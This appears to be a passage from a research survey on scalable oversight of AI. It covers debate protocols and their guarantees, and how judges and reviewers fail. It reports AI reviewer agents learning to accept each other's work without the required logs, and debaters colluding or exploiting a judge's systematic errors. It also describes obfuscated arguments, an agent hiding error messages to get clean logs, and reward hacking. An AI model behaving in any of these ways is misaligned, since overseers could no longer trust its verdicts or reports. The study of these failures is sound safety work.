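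The value of each new judge therefore depends mainly on whether it has access to something the others lacked. Mason and Anand tested this on 200 questions with four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Without checks, accuracy was 75.8%. When a checker verified 30% of the answers, accuracy rose to 87.6% if those answers were chosen by length, and to 90.2% if they were chosen by the uncertainty in the model's word probabilities. Checking a random 30% would have given about 83%, if the checker corrected every error it found. Most of the gain therefore came from checking the answers, and the choice of signal added a smaller amount. It is not known whether a model trained to deceive could make its probabilities misleading too.

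### Reviewers that learn not to check

Reviewers also have to use the access they have. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game developed by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang in which two AI agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves a task and then accepts or rejects the other's work. It may accept only after receiving the complete log of that work. In the main version, the log is too long to send, so the agent may only reject.

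The agents start by following this rule. But the other agent's work is correct 87% of the time, and the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the truth, so an agent that rejects work for lacking the log usually learns that its verdict was wrong. It writes itself a note that the rule is too strict, and a few episodes later both agents accept work without the log. Shi and colleagues saw this shift begin in 93.6% of runs across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and two GPT-5.6 models.

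Both papers call this collusion, though nobody told the agents to cooperate against the rule, and the mechanism requires no agreement between them. Accepting is also a good guess in this game, because only 13% of the work is wrong. But if agents accept everything, the overseer can't use their verdicts to identify the work that is wrong.

The feedback was accurate, so more accurate feedback would not have helped. A penalty for accepting wrong work helps only if it is large enough for the agents' accuracy. Luo and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for a right verdict and $-1$ for a wrong one, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting wrong work. If the other agent is right with probability $p$, accepting without evidence still pays more than rejecting whenever

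$$\lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

This threshold is about 11 at 87% accuracy and 196 at 99%, so a fixed penalty stops working as the agents improve.

Luo and colleagues instead reward agents for basing verdicts on evidence. Accepting without the log always scores −1, rejecting without it scores 0, and a verdict based on the log scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. After they trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents' own work did not get detectably worse. The trained agents still accepted work in 92% of cases when the log arrived, so they had not learned to reject everything. A trained agent also mostly avoided accepting without the log when its partner was untrained, doing so in 8.5% of its verdicts.

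This result comes from one environment with pairs of agents. It also relies on a program outside the agents' control that compares the text of the log with the messages and checks whether the log arrived. Luo and colleagues note that their method does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess. A rule requiring a reviewer to understand a long proof is one example.

Once agents are in the habit of colluding, removing the reward may not stop them. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) told pairs of agents from three models that the reward had stopped. They still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes for the three models, and a payoff penalty had no significant effect. When Cahyono replaced one agent in a pair, the newcomer did not accept unverified work at first, but collusion formed again with the reward in place. Repairing the channel so that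 the evidence could get through stopped the collusion immediately, and the agents then rejected planted faulty work as reliably as new agents did.

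## What does debate guarantee, and what does it assume about the judge?

A judge who cannot read a whole argument may still be able to check one step. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to find a wrong step and show it to the judge. Whether this leads to the right answer depends on which debater may lie, how capable the debaters are, and what the judge has to get right. Since 2018, theorists have weakened the assumptions about the debaters much more than those about the judge.

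### The human oracle

The formal models represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers short yes-or-no questions such as "Does this study have a clear methodological flaw?" The task is a fixed procedure that may consult the oracle many times, such as a plan for reviewing every study of a drug. A claim is true if the procedure would end in "yes". Running the full procedure might take a million human judgments, and debate is meant to get the same result with far fewer.

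In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe training in which the debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's questions go to real people and take up their time.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei gave the first theorem about debate when they proposed it in 2018. In their model, both debaters have unlimited computing power, one of them may lie, and the judge is a reliable algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially many steps.

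The usual argument for results of this kind works by repeated halving. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes", and Bob knows that it ends in "no". Alice writes down what she claims the computer's memory contains halfway through. Bob disputes the first half if she is wrong about this and the second half if she is right. Either way, the disputed half starts correctly and ends wrongly. They keep halving the disputed part, and after 20 rounds only one step remains. The judge carries out that step and sees that Alice's result is wrong. If Alice's original claim is true, she can report every midpoint correctly, so Bob can't lead the judge to a wrong step.

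Each round of debate halves the part of the computation in dispute, so $n$ rounds narrow a computation of $2^n$ steps to a single step for the judge to check. Shamir showed that a single prover can also convince a verifier of any true PSPACE claim, but his result fails when the computation queries a black box, or oracle. Halving still works in that case, and if the last step is an oracle query, the judge asks a person.

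However, Bob has to know what the memory really contains at each midpoint. For an exponentially long computation, no real AI system could work this out.

### An honest debater with limited computing power

Doubly-efficient debate, from the 2023 paper, removes this requirement. The honest debater needs only slightly more time than carrying out the procedure once, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the procedure.

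In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a contract with 10,000 clauses, Bob may have to examine them all, but the human judge reads only the disputed one. The judge can also cross-examine the debaters by questioning separate copies of them that can't communicate with each other.

The honest debater would always win if people always gave the same answer to the same question. They don't, so the main theorem models human judgment as an oracle that answers yes with some probability. Alice now states a probability at each step, for instance a 75% chance that a rater would see a clear flaw in a particular study. The debaters then use that probability to draw the answer together. Each names a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep the fractional part, which is random as long as one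 of them follows the rules. Bob can stop at any step and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then asks many raters and compares the share who say yes with her figure.

Alice might try to divide a lie into errors too small for any challenge to expose. Suppose a procedure approves a contract only if raters object to none of its 1,000 clauses, and each clause has a 0.1% chance of an objection. The procedure approves the contract with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. If Alice puts the chance of an objection at zero for every clause, the procedure always approves it, although each of her figures is off by only 0.001.

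To exclude such cases, the theorem requires the procedure to be $K$-Lipschitz. If $O$ is the true oracle and $O'$ any other, this means

$$\left|P(\text{yes with }O)-P(\text{yes with }O')\right|\le K\times\text{largest difference between their answer probabilities}.$$

In the contract example, $K$ is at least 630. Under this condition, the debater who is right wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this probability. The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$, so for a procedure of $T$ steps, debate saves judgments only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$.

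The number of ratings doesn't grow with $T$, but it can still be large. Even for $K=1$, the published protocol tests a challenged probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million ratings. A computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. The theorem covers only arguments that a person could in principle check from beginning to end, and it assumes that the debaters predict human judgments very accurately.

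### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step gives up one advantage of the 2018 proposal, which is that the debaters explore only the part of the argument they disagree about. In recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, and Alice then splits that one. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can defeat this procedure.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice argues that no number from 2 up to the square root divides it. She splits this range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and neither debater can efficiently find out which, so Bob has to guess. Alice splits the interval he picks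 into ten more, and this continues for about 300 rounds. Bob's chance of reaching the factor is about $10^{-300}$, even though both debaters knew from the start that Alice's claim was false.

This is an obfuscated argument. It is easy to produce because its author doesn't need to know where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that such arguments also emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments. A judge who accepts every argument in which Bob can't locate a flaw will let false claims win, but a judge who rejects every argument in which a flaw would be hard to locate will reject many honest ones.

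### Prover-estimator debate

Bob knows that one of the ten subclaims is false but not which one, and recursive debate only lets him point at a single subclaim. Prover-estimator debate lets him express what he knows as probabilities. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and they proceed as follows.

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
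2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the current claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims. He can say, for example, that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's distribution and combines them by an agreed rule. This tests whether his new probabilities fit his earlier one. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains on average and Bob loses the same amount.
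5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. After $d$ rounds, the judge answers the question that remains, and Alice gains if Bob's last probability was wrong in the direction she named.

For the second and fourth steps, let $\hat p$ be Bob's earlier probability and $m$ the combined result of the sampled answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Alice earns $m-\hat p$ if she called his probability too low, $\hat p-m$ if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. The protocol multiplies these amounts by a weight that grows each round. Alice also gets a small opening reward if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches hers.

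In the ten-interval example, suppose Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks a subclaim and calls 0.9 too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so she averages 0. She also averages 0 if she calls it too high. Alice therefore gains nothing on average from hiding the flaw, even though Bob hasn't found it.

### Why honest arguments must be stable

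The same defence can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her main claim rests on ten subclaims, each subclaim rests on ten final claims, and all 100 final claims must be true for her argument to hold. All 100 are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false. He gives the main claim a probability of 0, each subclaim 0.9 and each final claim 0.99. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so Alice can gain only at the end, when the judge confirms a final claim and she earns 0.01.

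If Bob had been honest, Alice would have earned the opening reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $\rho$ is the factor by which the weights grow in each round. With $\rho=4$ and two rounds ($d=2$), this reward is $1/64\approx0.016$. Bob therefore loses less by lying than by telling the truth.

The theorem prevents this by requiring $\rho$-stability. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, however the errors are related. If ten subclaims must all be true, $\rho$ has to be at least 10, because the ten answers can be wrong in different cases, which makes the combined answer wrong with probability $10\epsilon$.

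An argument that rests on a majority of the evidence is much more stable. Suppose Alice cites 99 studies of a drug, of which 66 correctly report that it works. To deny that most of the studies support the drug, Bob has to claim that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. His probability for at least one study must then be off by $17/66\approx0.26$, so $\rho$ is about 3.9. If both levels of the argument had this form, Bob would lose at least 0.066 at the end by lying, well above the 0.016 he would save.

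If $M$ is Alice's total reward, the two guarantees are

$$E[M]\ge\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}\quad\text{for an honest Alice},\qquad E[M]\le\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta\quad\text{for any Alice}.$$

The first guarantee holds against any Bob, however powerful, if Alice's argument is stable and she can answer all of its subclaims. The second doesn't require stability. Some Bob can hold Alice to this limit, but he needs more computing power the smaller $\eta$ is. A dishonest Alice therefore gains nothing from an unstable argument, but an honest Alice may lose if she can't find a stable one.

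The second guarantee has several weaknesses. It is an average over many questions, and Bob may need a different strategy for each strategy of Alice's. The proof constructs his strategy with an algorithm that requires the true answers, so it establishes that a good strategy exists without giving developers a way to find it. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This is about a billion for ten subclaims and about $10^{89}$ for 99 studies. (The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the 2026 version corrects.)

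Bob must also know what Alice knows. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a less technical account of the protocol. In a discussion of it, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have the same abilities, for example because they are copies of one model. A stronger Alice could steer the argument in ways that Bob couldn't counter.

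### Barnes's objection

In the same discussion, Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She noted that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and she thought the protocol failed to do this for the examples in her original post. To her, the stability requirement seemed to rule out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

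Irving agreed with her assessment and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, disagreed in part. He thought the result should matter to the many people who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He also wanted to study how often debaters can find stable arguments in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving had proved that a stable version of an argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but judges may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent.

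Barnes was discussing the 2025 definition. The corrected one allows an argument with ten necessary subclaims if $\rho=10$, but Alice's guaranteed reward then falls to $1/10^{d+1}$. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as $10^d$, as fast as the number of final claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and using debate for claims that rest on empirical evidence. That would cover many of Barnes's cases, but not a long informal argument in which every step matters.

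### A test with reinforcement learning

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both started as copies of the same Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in others. Larger language models stood in for the human oracle.

Neither debater learned reliably. The estimator's errors fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave all of them probabilities near 0.5.

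Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty at equilibrium don't necessarily lead to honesty under gradient-based training. This is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth one, or at most 20 times. By the standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point, the prover hardly changed, and it may have learned nothing. The estimator's training also differed from the theory, because it was rewarded for accurate probabilities instead of for the prover's losses. Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, yet they list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They didn't test obfuscated arguments and don't regard the result as a refutation of the protocol.

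### Choosing subclaims by their weight

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. He doesn't estimate any probabilities. At the end, the judge checks Alice's answer to the last subclaim.

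Bob picks subclaims according to how much they matter. He gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge0$ so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is called the fractional block sensitivity:

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge1\ \text{ for every set }B\text{ of errors that would change the conclusion}.$$

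He then picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

Bob gives a weight of $1/17$ to each of the 66 studies, out of 99, that Alice cites in support. Any 17 of them have a total weight of 1, and all 66 weights sum to $66/17\approx3.9$. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, a single error could change the conclusion, so each of the 50 would need a weight of 1 and $\rho$ would be 50. Bob could then object that the argument is too sensitive.

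Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this $\rho$ equals the stability parameter of their prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues show that their own protocol catches a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ over $d$ rounds. For two rounds with 99 studies each, this lower bound is about 6.6%, so 44 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability, even though the full argument has 9,801 final claims.

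The guarantee now holds for each question separately, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Bob only has to calculate the weights and draw at random, so he also doesn't need to know what Alice knows. A trusted program could do the calculation and the draw, at least when the agreed rule is as simple as a majority. Alice still has to be able to answer her own subclaims, and the judge has to be able to see that they support the claim.

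A second theorem gives a minimum number of oracle queries for all such protocols. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the final questions are all different. To be right with probability $1-\epsilon$, Bob and the judge together must query the oracle at least $(1-2\epsilon)\rho^d$ times. For 95% reliability with two rounds ($d=2$), they need at least 15 queries if $\rho=4$. If a claim depends on ten subclaims, each of which depends on ten more, and all must be true, they need at least 90 queries, which is hardly better than checking all 100 final claims.

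This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate using few human judgments, because Bob's own predictions of human judgments also count towards the limit. In that protocol, he would check all 100 claims himself and show the judge one.

The limit confirms much of Barnes's objection, because it applies to fragile arguments under any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box. It does not rule out one of the hopes she described, that debaters who understand a subject may see which part of an argument is wrong without checking every claim in it.

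### Proofs without a second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to debate for a different reason. Debate assumes that the developers have given both models the right incentives, that the models are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. They drop the second model and return to interactive proofs with one prover.

A proof of this kind can't work for every procedure that consults a black box, because if the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the procedure is $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the black box's answers change. Suppose a procedure follows the majority of 10,000 human judgments, and 60% of them favour "yes". To convince the verifier that the majority said "no", a prover has to falsify at least 10% of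 the answers. If the verifier checks 29 of the 10,000 answers at random, it has a more than 95% chance of finding a false one.

The prover must fix its list of answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. It must also prove that the procedure leads from those answers to its claimed result. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could otherwise adjust the list between questions, so Chen and colleagues make it send checksums of the answers in advance. In their most efficient protocol for robust procedures, the security proof relies on cryptography and covers only provers with limited computing power. Their other protocols for these procedures cover provers with unlimited computing power but take the verifier longer. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for oracles with a special algebraic structure, which suits a database better than human judgment.

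These single-prover proofs require a precise description of the whole procedure at the start, so a developer who doesn't have one can't use them, however robust the conclusion is. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice can instead develop her argument as the debate proceeds.

### Rewinding the prover

A developer can save an AI model's state and restore it later, which isn't possible with other untrusted provers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make single-prover proofs more efficient. The verifier asks the prover about one answer, restores the prover's earlier state, and asks about another. The prover can't adapt its second reply to the first question because its restored state contains no record of that question. It is therefore in the same position as a prover that wrote down all its answers beforehand.

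The protocol needs no cryptography and is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The number of oracle questions is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and after some preparation the verifier's running time hardly depends on the size of the procedure. But soundness fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, as an AI agent with access to files or the internet easily could.

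Guan and colleagues measured computing time on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier that sees six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time. The procedure took a majority vote over many such views of the same image. With 67 million views, the verifier consulted the oracle about 80 times and took an eighth as long as running the procedure directly. Below about seven million views, running it directly was faster. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct calculation. Guan and colleagues selected images with robust majorities and ran only honest provers, so the experiment doesn't test security, which depends on the proof.

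The table compares the assumptions of each protocol.

| Protocol | Who may lie | Other conditions | What people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | One debater with unlimited computing power | The honest debater also has unlimited computing power | One step |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One debater with unlimited computing power | Alice can write out the full argument; with noisy judgments, the result isn't too sensitive to them | One disputed step, or many ratings of it |
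| Prover-estimator debate | Either debater | Bob has Alice's abilities and somewhat more computing power; an honest Alice has a stable argument | One final claim per debate |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues | One debater with unlimited computing power | Bob can calculate the weights; an honest Alice has a stable argument | One final claim in each of about $\rho^d$ debates or more |
| Single-prover proof | The only prover | The procedure is robust, and the verifier has a full description of it | A random sample of questions |
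| Rewinding | The only prover, if it has no outside memory | The procedure is robust, and the verifier has a full description of it | A random sample of questions |

### Collusion between debaters

Most debate protocols assume that Bob wants to expose Alice's lies. Zero-sum rewards are supposed to ensure this. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets $-1$. If Bob sees a fatal flaw in Alice's argument, he gains 2 by pointing it out instead of keeping quiet. Alice gains 2 from his silence, so she can't offer him enough to make up for his loss and still come out ahead.

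Taking turns doesn't help them either, provided that honest play guarantees each of them an average of at least zero. If Bob breaks the deal by exposing today's lie, he gains 2 immediately, and Alice can't punish him by pushing his later average below zero. In the previous section's reviewing game, by contrast, both agents could earn more by accepting each other's work without evidence.

The argument applies only if the debaters care about nothing but these rewards. If Alice and Bob both value the acceptance of a particular false claim at more than 2, Bob will keep quiet. Their interests are then not fully opposed, even though the rewards still add up to zero. Two copies of one model are especially likely to share such a goal.

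A developer can also accidentally give the debaters a common interest. Suppose both debaters receive a bonus for finishing quickly. They can take turns conceding immediately and collect the bonus every time. If Bob breaks this arrangement, Alice can prolong later debates so that he loses future bonuses.

Debaters can also end up behaving as if they had colluded, even if they never agreed to. Training reinforces only behavior that a model tries, so if no copy of the model ever points out a certain kind of flaw, no copy is rewarded for doing so, and all of them may continue to ignore it.

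Zero-sum rewards also stop once training ends. In the scheme that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe for a finished model, Alice and Bob still debate, but no person judges the outcome. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Bob no longer gets a reward for objecting, so the developer has to rely on the behavior Bob learned in training.

This problem does not arise when there is no second AI system, as in single-prover proofs or in the protocol of Li and colleagues if a trusted program takes Bob's place. Rewinding still carries a related risk, because a prover that can leave notes for its restored self can coordinate its answers across questions.

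### Human judgment as the definition of truth

All of these models define a correct claim partly by the human oracle's answers. For example, if the question is whether most studies support a drug, the theorems guarantee the result of having people judge every study and counting their verdicts without error. With a noisy oracle, the definition uses the probability that a person says yes.

The theory therefore allows for random disagreement between raters, but it counts a judgement as correct if nearly all raters make it, even when they are mistaken. Suppose 40 of the 66 favourable studies share a statistical flaw that raters consistently overlook. Formally, the correct answer is still that most studies support the drug. Alice has to defend that answer if she is honest, and Bob will lose if he points out the flaw.

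## What happens to debate when the judge errs systematically?

If raters consistently overlook a statistical flaw, Bob loses the debate if he points it out. Adding raters would not help, because they would overlook it too. Random errors are much less of a problem.

Suppose a judge favours the honest debater 70% of the time, and each verdict is independent of the others. The majority of 15 verdicts is then right 95% of the time. Training can work even with single verdicts, because honesty is rewarded more often than lying. Now suppose the judge is always right on some kinds of question, which make up 70% of the total, and always wrong on the rest. Its overall accuracy is the same, but 15 verdicts on a question are no better than one, and training always rewards the liar on the kinds it misjudges.

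Debaters can also steer the judge towards its errors. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 final claims that must all be true, and the judge consistently misjudges 1% of such claims. The chance that it misjudges at least one of the 100 is $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$. If Bob can tell which one, he can pick it and defeat the true claim. When Alice defends a false claim, she can try to arrange her argument so that the judge accepts its false step.

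Experiments confirm that averaging does little against shared or repeated errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from five small language models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, using the average of eight verdicts from a weaker model as the reward. When no second debater criticised the answers, the reward rose while accuracy fell, because the model learned to exploit errors that the judge kept making.

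### How a safety case divides the assumption

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

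Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the developer argues for their accuracy indirectly, using a hypothetical procedure $M$ that would expand every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$, and that $M$'s answers are mostly true. The theorems about debate address only the first claim.

Whether $M$'s answers are true depends partly on the judge, which in this scheme is a model that simulates human judgment. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume both that the human judgments have limited systematic error compared with reality and that the simulation has limited systematic error compared with the human judgments. If people misjudge 3% of the questions and the simulation differs from them on 2%, the simulated judge is wrong on at most 5%.

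The two parts need different evidence. For the human part, the developer could run trial debates on mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers. But people who judge mathematics well may not judge research strategy well. Where the answers aren't known, the developer can look only for biases it already knows about. It is also unclear how low the error has to be.

The main worry with the simulation is that the judge model deliberately misrepresents what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The developer could try to show that the judge model is incapable of this, but that argument may fail if judging requires a capable model. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

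Even accurate verdicts on single claims may not be enough. Alice could use a word with one meaning in one subclaim and a different meaning elsewhere. A judge who sees only the final claims would find each one true and miss the inconsistency.

The sketch also requires finished research papers to pass several debates in a row. This protects against a chance error by the judge, but not against a kind of flaw the judge never recognises.

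### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. This works for weaknesses the developer knows about. To cover unknown weaknesses, we can assume that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, without assuming which ones.

Bob then gets a new right. He chooses a rule $R$ that marks some questions as rejected, with $R(x)=1$ for a rejected question $x$, and he may rewrite the judge's answers to those questions however he likes. The only restriction is

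$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[R(x)=1]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions over which the developer has measured or assumed the error rate. If the judge's errors really make up no more than this share, Bob can reject exactly the questions it gets wrong and correct the answers. But he can also replace correct answers with false ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice therefore wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of this size.

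In the drug example, raters say that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, but 40 of the 66 have a flaw that the raters overlook. Bob has to change at least 17 answers to overturn the majority, which requires $\varepsilon\ge17/99\approx17\%$ if $\mu$ gives the 99 questions equal weight. When Bob can change 17 answers, Alice can defend a true majority only if at least 67 studies support the drug. If 60 studies really support it, she loses even though her claim is true and the raters made no mistakes.

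The choice of $\mu$ matters even more. Suppose it covers a million questions of the kind people normally answer, including the 99 studies. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, Bob may reject 50,000 questions, so he can rewrite all 99 answers and Alice cannot win. The developer could instead use the questions that reach the judge after the debaters have trained, a distribution it can observe. But these may be strange questions on which nobody knows how often people are wrong.

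Bob also can't write down his decision for every possible question, so a protocol could save a copy of him at the start, restore that copy for each question, and ask it whether Bob rejects that question. The overseer can test the limit by asking the copy about random questions from $\mu$. But Bob then has to work out in advance which kinds of answers he will want to change, which may be very hard for a real system.

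To estimate $\varepsilon$, the overseer could have larger, more expert teams spend more time on a sample of questions, but this would miss errors that the experts share with the ordinary judges. The overseer could instead raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops doing useful work and then lower it a little. The protection would then depend on how much usefulness the developer is willing to give up, and might be less than safety requires.

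### Limited evidence and false beliefs

A judge can make systematic errors without having a psychological bias. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) provides a mathematical framework for debate and proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. If the judge can read only part of the evidence, the most persuasive answer may be false.

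Suppose 60 of 100 studies support a drug. Alice says 60 and Bob says 50, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins. The judge has time for ten studies, so Alice shows five that support the drug and Bob shows five that don't. The judge estimates 50, and Bob wins. Repeating the debate will give the same result. Bob has 40 unfavourable studies to show, so the evidence starts to favour Alice only when the judge has read more than 80 studies.

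This judge can't work out the true number even knowing that the debaters choose their evidence, because the debaters could produce the same five-to-five split if that number were anywhere from 5 to 95. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice commit to a result for every study, so that Bob can challenge a false one.

An evaluator can also err because it has false beliefs about what an AI system has done. Suppose an agent writes programs and sometimes hides error messages, so that a broken program can have a clean log. The evaluator values a working program at 10 and a broken one at $-10$, and believes that 80% of programs with clean logs work. It rates a program with a clean log at $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$. If only 40% of these programs work, their true average value is $-2$, and training on the evaluator's ratings would reward the agent for hiding errors. Leon Lang has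 studied how an overseer could infer an evaluator's values when the evaluator has such false beliefs.

An overseer who knows what the evaluator believed can try to correct for that belief. Let $w$ be the value of a working program and $h$ the value of a broken one with a clean log. The rating gives one equation, $0.8w+0.2h=6$. The true values $w=10$ and $h=-10$ satisfy it, but so do $w=5$ and $h=10$, which would make hidden failures better than working programs. More ratings of this kind from the same evaluator can't show which pair is correct.

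A second evaluator with the same values but different beliefs could resolve the ambiguity. If this evaluator thinks half of the programs with clean logs work, it gives a rating of 0, which adds the equation $0.5w+0.5h=0$. The two equations together have only one solution, $w=10$ and $h=-10$. In general, ambiguity remains whenever two sets of values would produce all the same ratings. An overseer could correct a debate judge's known misconception in the same way, but would need an accurate description of the misconception.

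### Rhetoric and human judges

Debaters can look for gaps in people's knowledge and for weaknesses in how people read arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories that had known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

In 64 of the 68 debates, one side's later speeches used a technique meant to exploit a human bias: anchoring on information introduced early, logical fallacies, jargon or greater length. The other four debates were ordinary. The side accusing the culprit used the technique in half of the 64 debates, and the other side used it in the rest. After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate, with a bonus for choosing correctly.

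The techniques moved judgments towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If people would otherwise be right 60% of the time, this shift would lower their accuracy to about 51% when the liar uses a technique. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study doesn't show which technique is the most dangerous.

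The setup may overstate how much these techniques would matter in a real debate. When Liu and colleagues gave one side a new technique, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy. They also tried each debate on six language models first and kept it only if the technique changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other.

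An opponent who exposed the technique might well help. About 30% of participants could identify which side had used one, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for participants who could not. This doesn't prove that a warning would work, because those who noticed may have been more careful readers.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story used only one order, so this compares two stories with two others. Some of the difference may come from how hard the stories were to judge.

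People may also trust an AI system because it is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants who researched a model's answers online in law, surgery and translation became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to the model scored 69%. Those who also saw its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

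These one-turn arguments are much weaker than a full debate, so the result is only weak evidence about debate itself. It does suggest that any protocol should beat the baseline of a person who answers when they know the answer and otherwise defers to the model. Such a person can appear to be a good overseer, and Recchia and colleagues argue that this strategy probably contributed to earlier positive results. The strategy provides no oversight once the person no longer knows any of the answers.

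### People and weaker models as judges

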